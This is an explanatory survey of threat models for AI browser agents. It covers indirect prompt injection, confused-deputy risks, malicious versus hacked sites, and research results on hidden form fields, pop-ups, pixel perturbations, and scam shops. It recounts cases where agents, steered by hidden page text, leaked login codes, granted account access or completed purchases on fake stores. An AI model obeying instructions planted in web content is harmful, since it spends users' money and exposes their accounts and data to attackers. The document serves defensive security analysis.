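# Threat models for AI browser agents: malicious sites, hacked sites and user-posted content

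## How a browser agent reads a page and what a threat model states

A browser agent is a language model and its supporting software, which together read web pages and act on them for a user by clicking, typing, filling in forms and buying things. Some agents come built into a browser, such as Perplexity's Comet. Others, such as the framework Browser Use, control an ordinary browser from outside. The model bases its actions on the text and images it receives, so anyone who writes part of a page has some chance of steering what the agent does next. A threat model is a statement of who might try this, what they could do, and what the defender assumes.

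Suppose an online marketplace lists a pair of headphones for $80, with a "Buy" button under the price. A customer's review appears further down the page, and an advertising company fills a box next to it with whatever advertisement it has just sold. The marketplace keeps the user's card on file, so paying takes only a click or two. The user is also logged in to a bank in another tab. The user tells the agent to read the reviews and buy the headphones if the reviews are good. At least three parties have written on this page, and the agent may read text from all of them before it spends the user's money.

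### The loop

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, a benchmark of tools for detecting injected instructions, write one step of a browser agent as a formula:

$$a_t = f(o_t, p_u, p_s, [H_t])$$

- $f$ is the model, typically one that accepts images as well as text.
- $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, meaning whatever the agent's software shows the model of the current page.
- $p_u$ is the user's request, here the sentence about the headphones.
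- $p_s$ is the system prompt, the standing instructions that come with the agent.
- $H_t$ is the history, $\{a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}\}$: the actions the agent has already taken. The square brackets mark it as optional, because some agents do without it.
- $a_t$ is the action that comes out, a function name with its arguments, such as a click on a particular element.

The harness, which is the ordinary code around the model, carries out $a_t$. The website changes, the harness takes a new observation $o_{t+1}$, and the loop runs again. On the marketplace page, the agent might scroll to the reviews, click "Buy", and then confirm the saved card. The user wrote $p_u$ once at the start, but the model reads a new $o_t$ from the web at every step, so on a long task most of what it reads probably comes from strangers.

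An observation can take several forms, and agents combine them. The simplest is a screenshot. Some harnesses draw a numbered box around everything clickable in the screenshot, or give the model a text list of those numbered items. Others send the page's images with machine-written captions. An observation can also include the accessibility tree, which is a simplified outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers and similar tools, or raw HTML, which is the page's own markup. To click an element, the model gives the element's number if it receives text, or coordinates if it receives only a picture.

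How an agent reads a page affects which attacks can reach it. One attack catalogued by Liu and colleagues adds an almost transparent form field to the page. The field is in the HTML but not in the text list of numbered items, so an agent that reads only the list doesn't receive it. Another attack changes pixel colours and works through the screenshot.

All of these forms drop information that the browser had. Iqbal (2026), who proposes a defence for browser agents in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, observes that once a harness has turned a page into text, "a third-party advertisement and the site's own checkout button are both just text". The browser had data showing that they came from different parties, but the model has to guess where each came from.

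### Why text on a page can work as an order

Indirect prompt injection is text or images that an attacker places in content the agent reads, meant to make the agent act for the attacker. In the formula, the attacker changes a single argument. The model receives a contaminated observation $o'_t$ in place of $o_t$ and returns

$$a'_t = f(o'_t, p_u, p_s, [H_t]),$$

which is the action the attacker wanted. The user's request, the system prompt and the model stay as they were. The action may also lead to another page that serves the attacker, so one bad observation can start a chain. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens the user's Reddit profile and replaces the email address on it, after which verification codes go to the attacker.

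Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues showed that an outsider could attack it remotely by leaving text where the model would later read it. They tested this on the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page a user had open, and found that text the user could not see still affected the model. They also warned that an injection could remain after the visit if the system copied it into a memory that later sessions read.

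Developers tell the model to ignore orders from web pages, and this helps somewhat, but the model still receives everything through one channel. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, describes trusted instructions and untrusted content as "concatenated together into the same stream of tokens", tokens being the fragments of text that a model processes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with the older problem of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text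 so far. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix.

Developers use tags to label each part of the stream as the system prompt, the user's message, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool, which includes web pages. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how the model represents those labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. Under the correct tag, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the entire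 conversation tagged as the user's words. The the result depended on how the text sounded, and the tag made almost no difference. That case study used one model, gpt-oss-20b, but the researchers report the same pattern in others.

In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier found the least confusion about who was speaking, and 70% of the time when it found the most.

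Not every crude injection works. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, an agent had to summarise a web page while holding a secret file. A plain hidden command to send the file away succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts against every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. When they reworded the command to sound like a more trusted source, it succeeded in 56 to 70%. They attribute the low figures more to familiarity with known attacks than to any real grasp of where text comes from, so a model may refuse an attack it met in training and obey a new one. This is a good reason to adopt the worst-case model assumption, which is that once a model reads hostile content, the attacker chooses its output.

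### What browsers already keep apart

Browsers have long had to handle pages with content from several parties. Their rules for this concern code, and a few terms are enough to understand them.

The browser turns a page's HTML into a tree of elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM. The price, the button and the review are nodes in that tree. A script is code that runs in the page and can read and rewrite the tree. An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (the protocol), host (the server's name) and port (the number of the connection point on that server). Two product pages on the marketplace share an origin. The bank has a different one, as would an unencrypted copy of the marketplace.

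A browser's same-origin policy stops code from one origin reading another origin's content. For example, a script on a marketplace page cannot read the balance in a bank's tab, even though the same browser displays both. An agent that reads one tab and then acts in the other can carry information between the two sites despite this policy.

A frame is a region of a page that shows its own document, often from another origin. The marketplace puts its advertisement in a frame, so scripts inside the advertisement cannot touch the price or the button. Code that a site includes directly in its page is not isolated in this way. *Securing Frame Communication in Browsers* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) gives the example of Yelp, a review site that showed restaurants on a Google map. To get an interactive map, Yelp had to include Google's script in its own page. The script ran with Yelp's privileges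 and could have altered reviews or taken customers' data, so Yelp had to trust Google completely.

The customer's review has no frame either. The marketplace's server sends it as part of the page, so the browser treats the customer's words and the operator's price as belonging to one origin. A malicious reviewer could therefore attempt cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script into the pages of an honest site and the browser runs it with that site's authority. Sites prevent this by sanitizing the text that users submit, which means stripping or disarming anything executable in it. But as Iqbal points out, an injection in plain language contains nothing executable. A sanitizer that is working as designed lets it through. A person reading the review would ignore an instruction addressed to a machine, but the agent might follow it.

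### The confused deputy

A browser agent often has a great deal of power because it works inside the user's logged-in sessions, so bad instructions can do more harm. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its authority can trick it into using that authority.

The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

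Hardy traces the fault to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, with no way to specify which one applied to a given file. He notes that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and "became wrong" only when somebody gave the compiler the extra licence. Similarly, a model that summarises reviews in a browser with no logins or saved data can do limited harm if a review misleads it, but the same model becomes dangerous once it has a saved card and an open bank session.

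Ordinary browsers have had this problem too. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a legitimate site. The browser attaches the visitor's cookies, which keep the visitor logged in, so the site treats the request as the visitor's own. *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection*, by Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues, describes browsers under this attack as confused deputies. Gmail was vulnerable to it in late 2007, according to *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008). The most popular defence is for the site to put a secret value in its own forms and refuse requests that lack it, since a malicious page elsewhere cannot guess the value. This gives little protection against a misled agent, because the agent opens and submits the site's own form, which contains the secret value.

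*Agentic Browser Security*, an August 2025 post by Chaikin and Sahib for the browser company Brave, demonstrates how far an agent's authority can extend. They placed hidden instructions in a Reddit comment, and a user then asked Comet to summarise the page. The agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, fetched a one-time login code from their open Gmail session, and posted both in a reply to the comment, where the attacker could read them. The user did nothing after asking for the summary. The attack needed no script in Reddit's page and no stolen Gmail password, because the agent had "the user's full privileges across authenticated sessions". Brave was developing a competing agent at the time, and Willison remarks that this leaves it open to the same criticism. He goes further than Brave and expects that nobody can build this kind of product safely.

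Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both names a file and grants the right to write to it. A user could then give the compiler only those files that the user had the right to write to. David C argues that this remedy does not carry over neatly to language models because they are "inherently confusable", so designers should limit the damage with ordinary code outside the model. He quotes a rule from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. On the marketplace page, this rule would be safe but would stop the agent from doing what the user asked. A reviewer has no right to charge the user's card, so an agent that had read the review could no longer buy the headphones. Any workable design must specify more precisely which writers on the page the agent should trust, and for what.

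### What a threat model has to state

A threat model for a browser agent needs to state the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, the components the defender trusts, and the attacks it leaves out. Liu and colleagues organise theirs around goals, capability and background knowledge, while Iqbal is more explicit about trust and exclusions.

For Liu and colleagues, the attacker's goal is to make the agent carry out actions the attacker chose instead of its task, with results such as click fraud, malware downloads or leaked personal data. This goal can be divided further into control-flow hijacking and outcome manipulation. In control-flow hijacking, the agent performs an operation that the user's task never called for, such as a bank transfer. In outcome manipulation, the agent searches, compares and pays just as the user asked, but the outcome is wrong, such as the purchase of a worse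 pair of headphones. A check that looks for unexpected operations might catch the bank transfer but will probably miss the bad purchase.

An attacker's capability is what they can change. In *WAInjectBench* the attacker is either the site's owner, who can alter anything on the page, or a malicious user of the site, who can upload images and post text. The paper is inconsistent about an attack called VPI, which its table assigns to a malicious user and its text to the site's owner. This may be because VPI covers pop-ups as well as emails and messages. Adding a pop-up normally requires control over the page, while anyone with an account can send a message.

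Attackers vary in how much they know about the agent. At one extreme, a white-box attacker has the model's internal parameters, the system prompt and the types of observation the agent uses, while at the other, a black-box attacker has none of these. The pixel attack mentioned above needs white-box access. Attacks that plant posts on Reddit or issues on the code-hosting site GitLab do not, and they are a more plausible threat to ordinary users of commercial agents.

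The list of trusted components may be the most important part of a threat model, though readers can easily overlook it. Iqbal trusts the user, the browser and the harness, but not the model's judgment. He also distrusts everything in third-party frames and everything that a third party's script has written into the page. He makes the honest-owner assumption, which is that the operator of the visited site places nothing hostile in the parts it controls and that whatever the operator's own server delivers is trustworthy. Taken literally, this assumption makes the customer's review trustworthy, because the marketplace's server delivers it along with the price. Whether the site is honest and whether its users' posts can be trusted are separate questions, and a threat model should answer both.

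Iqbal's threat model excludes attackers who control the visited site's own origin, attacks that span several pages, and attacks that only make the agent fail at its task. It also excludes attacks that don't need the agent, such as a script that could steal the data by itself. On 1,091 real web pages with injected attacks, 12.8% got past his system's planning stage, each at most as a request for the user's consent, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. That is a large improvement against hostile third parties. Readers can't tell from the percentages alone that they are no evidence about a fraudulent shop, where the attacker controls the site.

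### Attackers that web security had already named

Web security had a vocabulary for attackers well before there were agents, and much of it goes back to two papers of 2008 by the same three researchers. The one on cross-site request forgery distinguishes attackers by capability:

- The "forum poster" can submit limited content to an honest site, such as images or links. By choosing an image's address maliciously, the poster can make visitors' browsers send requests from the honest site's origin, but only of the simplest kind, the kind that by convention should change nothing on the receiving server.
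- The "web attacker" owns a domain name, holds a valid certificate for it and runs a web server. In 2008 this cost about $10. If a user visits, the attacker can make the browser send a wider range of requests to other sites.
- The "network attacker" controls the user's connection, for instance through a rogue wireless router.

The paper on frames, presented some three months earlier, adds the "gadget attacker", a web attacker who can also get an honest site to embed content of the attacker's choice. The advertiser on the marketplace page is close to this. Barth and colleagues did not think such access was hard to get. In an earlier study they had bought more than 50,000 advertising impressions for $30, each of which rendered their content in a user's browser. *Towards a Formal Foundation of Web Security*, by Akhawe, Barth and colleagues, later extended the term to anyone who can inject limited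 content into an honest site, "ranging from comments on a blog to gadgets in a mashup" (a mashup is a page assembled from several sources). This broader definition covers both the reviewer and the advertiser.

This grouping is defensible for a browser, since ads and reviews both put third-party content on a legitimate page. For an agent, it loses a useful distinction, because the advertiser's frame has its own origin, which a harness could in principle check, and the review does not.

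The network attacker changes least. Akhawe and colleagues assume that this attacker cannot tamper with encrypted traffic between honest parties. Under that assumption, the marketplace page reaches the agent unchanged if it is encrypted. If a page is unencrypted, the network attacker can rewrite all of it and has as much control over it as if the agent were visiting the attacker's own site.

Browser agents change the threat from forum posters more than the threat from other attackers. In 2008, a forum poster's power was measured by the kind of request an image link could trigger, which made the poster a weak attacker. An agent that reads a post and follows its instructions can press buttons, fill in forms and open the user's mail. The poster has the same abilities on the site as before, but the harm a post can cause now depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

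The older papers also exclude some threats that are relevant again for browser agents. Both leave out phishing, in which the attacker fools a person, to focus on what the browser itself permits. Prompt injection is closer to phishing than to any threat they list, except that the attacker fools the agent. Both also leave out cross-site scripting, so neither has a term for an attacker who takes control of an honest site's pages; their web attacker owns the malicious site from the start.

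## The attacker who runs the website

Suppose a criminal built the headphone marketplace. The page looks the same as before, but the criminal created everything on it, including the price, the "Buy" button and the reviews. A site-owner attacker like this one controls everything a website serves, whether by owning the site or by taking it over. The closest older equivalent is the web attacker of the 2008 papers.

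### What the owner can and cannot do

The site's owner controls everything the agent observes on the page, including the HTML, the scripts, elements hidden from people, and the colour of each pixel. The owner's server also answers each request separately, so if it can recognise an agent, it can send the agent one page and human visitors another. A user who opened the site to check would then find nothing wrong. Many users won't check, and Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) argue in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* that it hardly matters whether a person could spot an attack if the agent works with little or no supervision.

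The owner can also respond to the agent while it browses. Every click that loads a new page reaches the owner's server, and a script can read what the agent types into a form before the agent submits it. If the agent ignores one trick, the owner can try another on the next page. The owner also learns about the user, since an agent that searches the shop for "wireless headphones under $100" reveals most of its instructions.

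These powers apply only within the owner's site. The same-origin policy keeps the owner's scripts out of the user's bank and email. The owner can't see the user's request, the system prompt or what the agent did on earlier sites unless the agent reveals them. The owner also can't fake the site's address. A criminal can copy Walmart's logo and layout, but the browser can still identify the page as coming from another domain.

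A browser agent that can read several sites weakens the first of these limits. According to the University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, the same-origin policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

### When the attacker needs the agent

Iqbal excludes attacks whose goal the attacker could reach with their own scripts or content, without the agent. Text can't do anything by itself, so whatever it achieves must go through the agent. A script that runs directly in the page can already rewrite the page and read its forms, so this test excludes many attacks that use one. Iqbal wrote the test for third parties, but it is worth applying to site owners too, because they can do so much without the agent.

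Take three goals that the criminal behind the marketplace might have:

1. The criminal wants the card number that the agent types at the checkout. This doesn't need an agent. The form belongs to the criminal, and a human customer who typed the number would lose it in the same way.
2. The criminal wants to sell a $10 pair of headphones for $80. This doesn't need an agent either, since the criminal writes the description, the price and the reviews, and people fall for such shops too.
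3. The criminal wants to move money out of the user's bank account. This does need the agent. The criminal's scripts can't touch the bank's page, but an agent working in the user's browser can open it and make a transfer.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) examines another goal that an attacker needs the agent to achieve. Many services have a consent screen where an account holder can give an outsider access to the account. The outsider can't press the approval button, but an agent in the account holder's session can. In the paper's tests, injected page text made agents grant access that the task had never mentioned. When the researchers replaced that text with a harmless note, the agents didn't send the approval request in any of 92 runs, so they were not approving access on their own.

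The test helps show where a defence is needed, but it doesn't rank attacks by harm, and a stolen card number may cost the user as much as a bank transfer. A harness can protect the bank account by blocking an agent that has read the shop's pages from acting on the bank's site. That rule doesn't protect the card number, because the agent typed it into the criminal's own form without leaving the shop's site.

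### Attacks that use control of the page

Liu and colleagues assign three attacks to site owners and quote a success rate for each: "up to 70%" for EIA, 86% for pop-ups and "up to 99.9%" for WebInject. All three figures come from tests on older models, and the original papers show that the rates depend heavily on test conditions.

In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) studied whether a compromised site could collect personal data from an agent that was filling in a form. They added an invisible field to the page, with text suggesting that the agent enter information such as the recipient's name there. If the agent did so, a script sent the information to the attacker and removed the field, and the agent carried on with its task. The attacker did not need to know the user's request.

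The agent they attacked was SeeAct, which chooses each action in two stages:

$$(\underline{e}, \underline{o}, \underline{v}) = \pi_1(i, T, A)$$

$$(e, o, v) = \pi_2(i, h, (\underline{e}, \underline{o}, \underline{v}), T, A)$$

Here $i$ is the screenshot, $h$ is the HTML, $T$ is the user's request and $A$ is the list of earlier actions. In the first stage, the model looks only at the screenshot and describes in words which element to use ($\underline{e}$), what to do with it ($\underline{o}$) and what to type ($\underline{v}$). In the second stage, it also receives the HTML and matches that description to a real element. An invisible field does not appear in the screenshot, so it can affect only the second stage. It can change where the agent types the name, but not what the agent types.

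Liao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4V and two sizes of the open model LLaVA on 177 steps involving personal data, using saved copies of real websites. The 70% is the highest success rate of any attack in the experiment, reached against GPT-4V with a fake field that copied the real one and sat just above it. Averaged over the eight positions tested, the same kind of field fooled GPT-4V 38% of the time, and at the very bottom of the page only 4%. It fooled the smaller LLaVA model about 5% of the time on average, but that model got only 10% of steps right when there was no attack, so the low figure is probably due to poor general ability rather than resistance to the attack.

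They also tried to get the agent to reveal the user's whole request, such as a sentence that names a flight, a date and an email address. This never worked with the invisible field, for the reason given above. When they made the injected text faintly visible, so that it appeared in the screenshot, GPT-4V typed out the full request in up to 16% of steps, but the LLaVA models still never did.

Under Iqbal's test, the 16% figure is more interesting. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary malicious scripts can already steal the personal details that people type into a compromised page. But nobody normally types the full request into the page, so the attacker needs the agent to disclose it. The malware scanner VirusTotal flagged none of the altered pages, and warnings in the system prompt left the success rates of both versions of the attack almost unchanged.

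The pop-up attack is cruder. Zhang and colleagues added clickable boxes to the screen wherever there was room. Each had a few words about the user's task, an instruction to click and a label such as "OK". They tested five models released in 2024 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Across web tasks and general computer tasks such as changing settings, the agents clicked the pop-up in an average of 86% of the steps where one appeared. On web tasks alone, the average was 73%. Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups, or labelling them as advertisements, reduced the rate by no more than a quarter.

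Zhang and colleagues had in mind advertisers, phishers and people who inject scripts into other people's sites. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker owns the site, because their attack adds the pop-up by editing the page's source code, which they consider more practical than altering screenshots.

These high rates assume that the attacker knows what the user asked for. On the web tasks, GPT-4o clicked pop-ups 62% of the time when they summarised the user's actual request, 8% when they used a model's guess at the request based on what was on the screen, and 1% when they showed a fake virus warning. A site owner doesn't know the request at first but may be able to work it out from the agent's searches and clicks, so GPT-4o's click rate on an owner's pop-ups would probably lie between 8% and 62%.

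Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025), in *EnvInjection*, describe the pixel attack that Liu and colleagues call WebInject. The attacker changes the page's colours by amounts too small for people to notice, chosen so that the model responds to the screenshot with a particular action $a^*$. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{p,\,d,\,H} -\log \Pr\big(a^* \mid p,\; M_d(I + \delta),\; H\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

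$I$ is the page's original pixels, and $M_d$ is the conversion from those pixels to a screenshot on monitor $d$, since monitors handle colour differently. The sum covers the requests $p$ that users are likely to make, the monitors they are likely to have, and a set of made-up action histories $H$. The constraint limits the change in any colour value to $\epsilon$, which was 16 on a 0 to 255 scale in the main experiments. Solving this requires white-box access to the model.

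Wang and colleagues tested five small open models and got average attack success rates between 96.3% and 97.5%. The 99.9% figure applies only to the best combinations of model and dataset. They did not test closed models such as those behind most commercial agents. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave exactly the chosen action, usually a click at a random point on the page, even if nothing harmful followed.

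An owner might want such a click for click fraud. If the advertisement sits in a frame from another origin, the owner's scripts can't click anything inside it, but the agent can. Wang and colleagues mention sending users to malicious pages and starting malware downloads, but these are weaker reasons because the owner's own scripts can already redirect a visitor or begin a download.

Later tests suggest that the headline rates don't carry over easily to other set-ups. Wang and colleagues tested pop-ups with four styles of written instruction against their five models, with success rates from 2.5% to 34.5%. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, tried an adapted version of EIA and counted a success only when the browser carried out the attacker's click. It worked in 4.8% to 9.6% of cases. This doesn't refute the 70%,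 because they changed the goal from filling in a field to selecting a product and used a blunter instruction. Their models were also older open ones, so neither result is much evidence about the commercial agents of late 2026.

*Harness Matters* (2026) points out that pixel attacks are tailored to specific models and do not generalise across agents. It treats prompt injection and deceptive design as the main practical risks instead. That seems right for a site owner who doesn't know which agent will visit, though someone targeting users of one popular open model might still find a pixel attack worthwhile.

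All three attacks also take place on a single page. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) observes that this is true of most injection attacks on agentic browsers, and that earlier work on these attacks does not explicitly study violations of the same-origin policy. Single-page attacks are the wrong focus when the attacker owns the site, because the owner needs an agent least on their own page.

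### Reaching the user's other accounts

Most of the attacker's goals that require the agent involve other sites, and achieving those takes much less than control of a whole website. In Brave's demonstration, a single Reddit comment was enough to extract a login code from the user's Gmail.

PleaseFix, a set of demonstrations by the security company Zenity, used content including emails, social posts, calendar invitations and web pages. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* reports that the attacks redirected ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome across services where the user was logged in, and reached email, files, accounts and local services. Some products asked for the user's approval along the way, but this did not reliably stop every chain of actions. The research did not confirm widespread exploitation. PointGuard AI sells security products, so it has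 some interest in making the threat sound serious, but the results are consistent with what Brave found in Comet.

An attacker who owns the site can write an injection of any length and keep rewording it until some agent obeys, and no moderator will delete it. The main disadvantage is having to attract visitors. A comment on Reddit already has an audience, but a criminal with a new online shop must bring in users or their agents through advertisements, spam or manipulated search results. Some criminals post links to their sites on legitimate ones for this reason.

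### Deception without an injection

An owner can also cheat the agent without trying to redirect it. In plain deception, the agent carries out the user's task as asked but relies on false information. With the $10 headphones, for example, the owner only has to lie about the product, and the lie works on an agent the same way it works on a person.

Guardio, a security company, tested this with Comet in its August 2025 report *Scamlexity*. It used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop from a single prompt, opened the shop in Comet, and asked the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet added the watch to the basket, filled in the saved address and credit card details, and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. In others, it refused because something looked suspicious, or stopped and asked the user to finish the checkout. Guardio doesn't report how often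 each outcome occurred, so the test shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is. Guardio also sells scam detection, so it has a commercial interest in the findings.

A detector for injected instructions would have found none in this shop. A check for unexpected operations would also have missed the attack, since the user had asked for a purchase. The honest-owner assumption is false here, so any defence that relies on it would treat the fake checkout as trustworthy.

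Iqbal's test would exclude the fake shop, because people have lost their card details to such shops for years without using an agent. That seems too strict. The user had already been fooled into opening the site, but could still have noticed the wrong address or a badly made page before typing in the card number. The agent removed that chance by filling in the saved details within seconds. A fairer test would be whether the agent falls for the scam more often than its user would have. That would require showing the same shops to people and agents, and Guardio tested only the agent.

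Guardio's second test raises the same issue. The researchers sent an email made to look like it came from a Wells Fargo investment manager, with a link to a real phishing page. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank, opened the link and helped the user fill in the fake login form. The user never saw the sender's address and may have trusted the page more because the agent had opened it.

Injection and deception can overlap. In a third test, Guardio hid text next to a fake captcha, saying that an agent was allowed to solve it for its user, and Comet clicked a button that downloaded a harmless file. This was an injection, since the text was addressed to the agent and people could not see it. But it worked by deceiving the agent about the button's purpose. The guidance text in EIA is similar. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) examines other cases, in which a site pressures an agent with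 signs of urgency, apparent approval from other customers, or extra steps that seem to belong to the task. A defence that depends on deciding whether text is an instruction will work poorly against all of these.

*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers*, a paper from May 2026, argues that earlier work on agentic browsers considered only prompt injection and missed social engineering, the tricks already used on the web to deceive people. Its threat model covers all the components of a browser and treats the agent as a confused deputy that can't tell the steps of its task from a traditional web attack. The researchers used this model to derive a taxonomy of 20 attacks, some from the web and some specific to language models, and implemented 18 of them. They found that 10 web threats can return, often in a stronger form, once untrusted page content can influence an agent. They repeated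 14 of the attacks on four major models from several vendors, and these worked too. They group the failures into five kinds and conclude that agentic browsers need a new architecture before they are ready for today's web.

The argument is convincing on its main point. The fake shop did real damage in Guardio's test without any injection, and the spread across vendors suggests that the problem isn't limited to one product. The counts are harder to interpret. An attack that reproduces on four models can succeed against each of them, but it might do so rarely or almost every time. Comet's mixed behaviour in the fake shop shows how wide that range can be.

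Against a hostile owner, the agent has to rely on information from outside the page. The most useful is the site's address, which the owner can't forge. If the user asks for something from Walmart, the harness can check that the domain is Walmart's before it releases a saved card. Lists of known bad sites help less with new ones. Google's Safe Browsing list was active in Comet during Guardio's tests, and it blocked neither the fake shop nor the phishing page. An unfamiliar shop is harder still to check, because there is no well-known domain to compare it with. The best protection there may be for the harness to stop before payment and show the user the address and the amount. Comet did hand the checkout back to the user in some of Guardio's runs, but only when the model happened to produce that action.

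## Whether a hacked legitimate site is the same attacker

An address check that exposes a fake Walmart site doesn't help if an attacker breaks into the real site and changes its pages, because the address is still correct. The attacker then controls what the agent reads there.

Liu and colleagues deal with this case in a single sentence. An attacker who compromises a site gains "owner-level control", they write, so for simplicity they treat hacked and malicious sites "equivalently". They don't spell out an argument, but the reasoning seems to be:

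1. What matters about an attacker is what they can place before the agent.
2. Someone who takes over a site can place anything there that its owner could.
3. An agent on that page therefore needs the same defences against either of them.

Grouping hacked sites with malicious ones does no harm in *WAInjectBench*. The benchmark gives each detector a piece of text or an image and checks whether the detector flags it. That input doesn't include the site's age or whether the user has an account there, so the detector has no basis for treating a hacked site differently. The attacks also work the same way. Liao and colleagues designed their invisible form field for a compromised site, and Liu and colleagues could list it under site owners without changing anything.

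This reasoning fails once the harness takes the site's identity into account. The model chooses an action from what it reads, but whether the harness carries out that action can depend on where the page came from and what the user has allowed before. Two attackers can therefore show the agent the same page and get different results. An intruder who takes over a successful site also gets what its owner had, which includes a good deal that a criminal with a new domain lacks.

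### What the intruder inherits

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) propose hiding from the agent every part of a page that the site's owner can't vouch for, such as customer reviews. They suggest doing this on trusted domains, from a list maintained by the browser or the user, and using less reliable defences on unknown pages. A new phishing site would not be on the list, but a hacked site may have been on it for years, and the intruder can write in the parts of the page that the agent still reads.

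*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with rules precise enough to work out what such an intruder would gain. The user lists the origins whose operators they trust, perhaps starting from a public database of site reputations. The harness treats everything from other origins as untrusted. On a listed origin, it follows the operator's labels on the page and trusts anything unlabeled. It hides untrusted text from the model until the model requests it, and records whether the model has done so. If the model has read nothing untrusted, the agent can click and submit forms on any listed site without asking the user.

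If someone hacks a listed site, the intruder's text counts as trusted. An agent that has read it can still act without approval on every other listed site, which are the sites where the user has accounts. Secrets keep some protection, because if an email provider labels its messages as readable only by the user and the provider, the agent would need the user's approval to send one to the hacked site.

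Zverev and colleagues tried 56 attacks against SPIDES from malicious sites, users' posts and third-party frames, and none succeeded. They assumed that trusted sites were well configured and left attacks on the sites themselves out of scope, so the result doesn't show whether SPIDES would stop attacks from a hacked site.

An intruder who takes over a site also gains access to its users' data and accounts. A forum's server may hold email addresses and private messages, and someone who controls it can read what people type at login and post in their names. The intruder doesn't need the agent for any of this, so a defence inside the agent can't prevent it. A password manager that checks the address before filling in a password won't help either, because the hacked site still has its real address.

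A hacked site also differs in reach from one the attacker built, because it already has visitors and a place in search results. The criminals behind SocGholish, malware that poses as a browser update, rely on this. According to the Dutch police's *International law enforcement initiate hunt on malware group SocGholish*, the malware has been a threat since 2017, and the group spreads it mainly by hacking legitimate WordPress sites.

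It is harder to say which attacker lasts longer. The real owner of a hacked site may notice the intruder and clean up, but a criminal's own site has no such owner. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025), a study of 690,502 phishing domains, reports a median of 16.3 days between registration and blocklisting for domains that attackers had registered, and 86 days for compromised ones.

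This probably doesn't show that hacked sites go undetected for longer, because the count starts when someone registers the domain, not when someone breaks in. Most established businesses have had their domains for years, so if half of the "compromised" domains were less than three months old when they appeared on a blocklist, many of them probably belonged to attackers from the start. Lim and colleagues counted a domain as compromised if none of their four tests for malicious registration flagged it. Among the compromised domains used against customers of the US Postal Service, 45% ended in .top, a suffix that costs about $1 and is popular with phishers.

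Other figures on detection are older and come from companies that sell website security. In TechRadar's *Many more websites are infected with malware than you might think*, one such company, SiteLock, reports that 93% of infected sites were missing from blocklists. Blocklist operators have some reason to hesitate, since listing a hacked shop turns visitors away from an honest business. Cleaning up a hacked site may not be enough either, because the intruder may have left a backdoor, a hidden way to return. Sucuri's *2023 Hacked Website & Malware Threat Report* found a backdoor on 49% of compromised sites.

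### Takeovers of part of a site

An intruder may control only part of a site. Three common cases are stored cross-site scripting, a hijacked subdomain and a hacked plugin, and they give the intruder quite different amounts of control.

In stored cross-site scripting, the site saves the attacker's script and sends it to everyone who opens the affected page. The script can rewrite everything the agent sees on that page. It can also submit the site's forms in the visitor's session, because it can read the secret values that normally prevent forged requests. This gives the attacker nearly as much power over that page and that visitor's account as the site's owner has. But the script runs only in browsers that open the page, so it can't search the site's database or act on the accounts of people who never open it.

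A bug of this kind lets someone who could only post content take control of the page, and the user can't tell that the bug exists. Nikolić and colleagues leave such bugs out of scope because they hold the site responsible for preventing them. That division of labour is reasonable, but sites often fail to prevent these bugs. Iqbal notes that MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, has ranked cross-site scripting among the two most dangerous every year since 2020. His defence would probably miss a stored script too, since it trusts whatever the site's server delivers.

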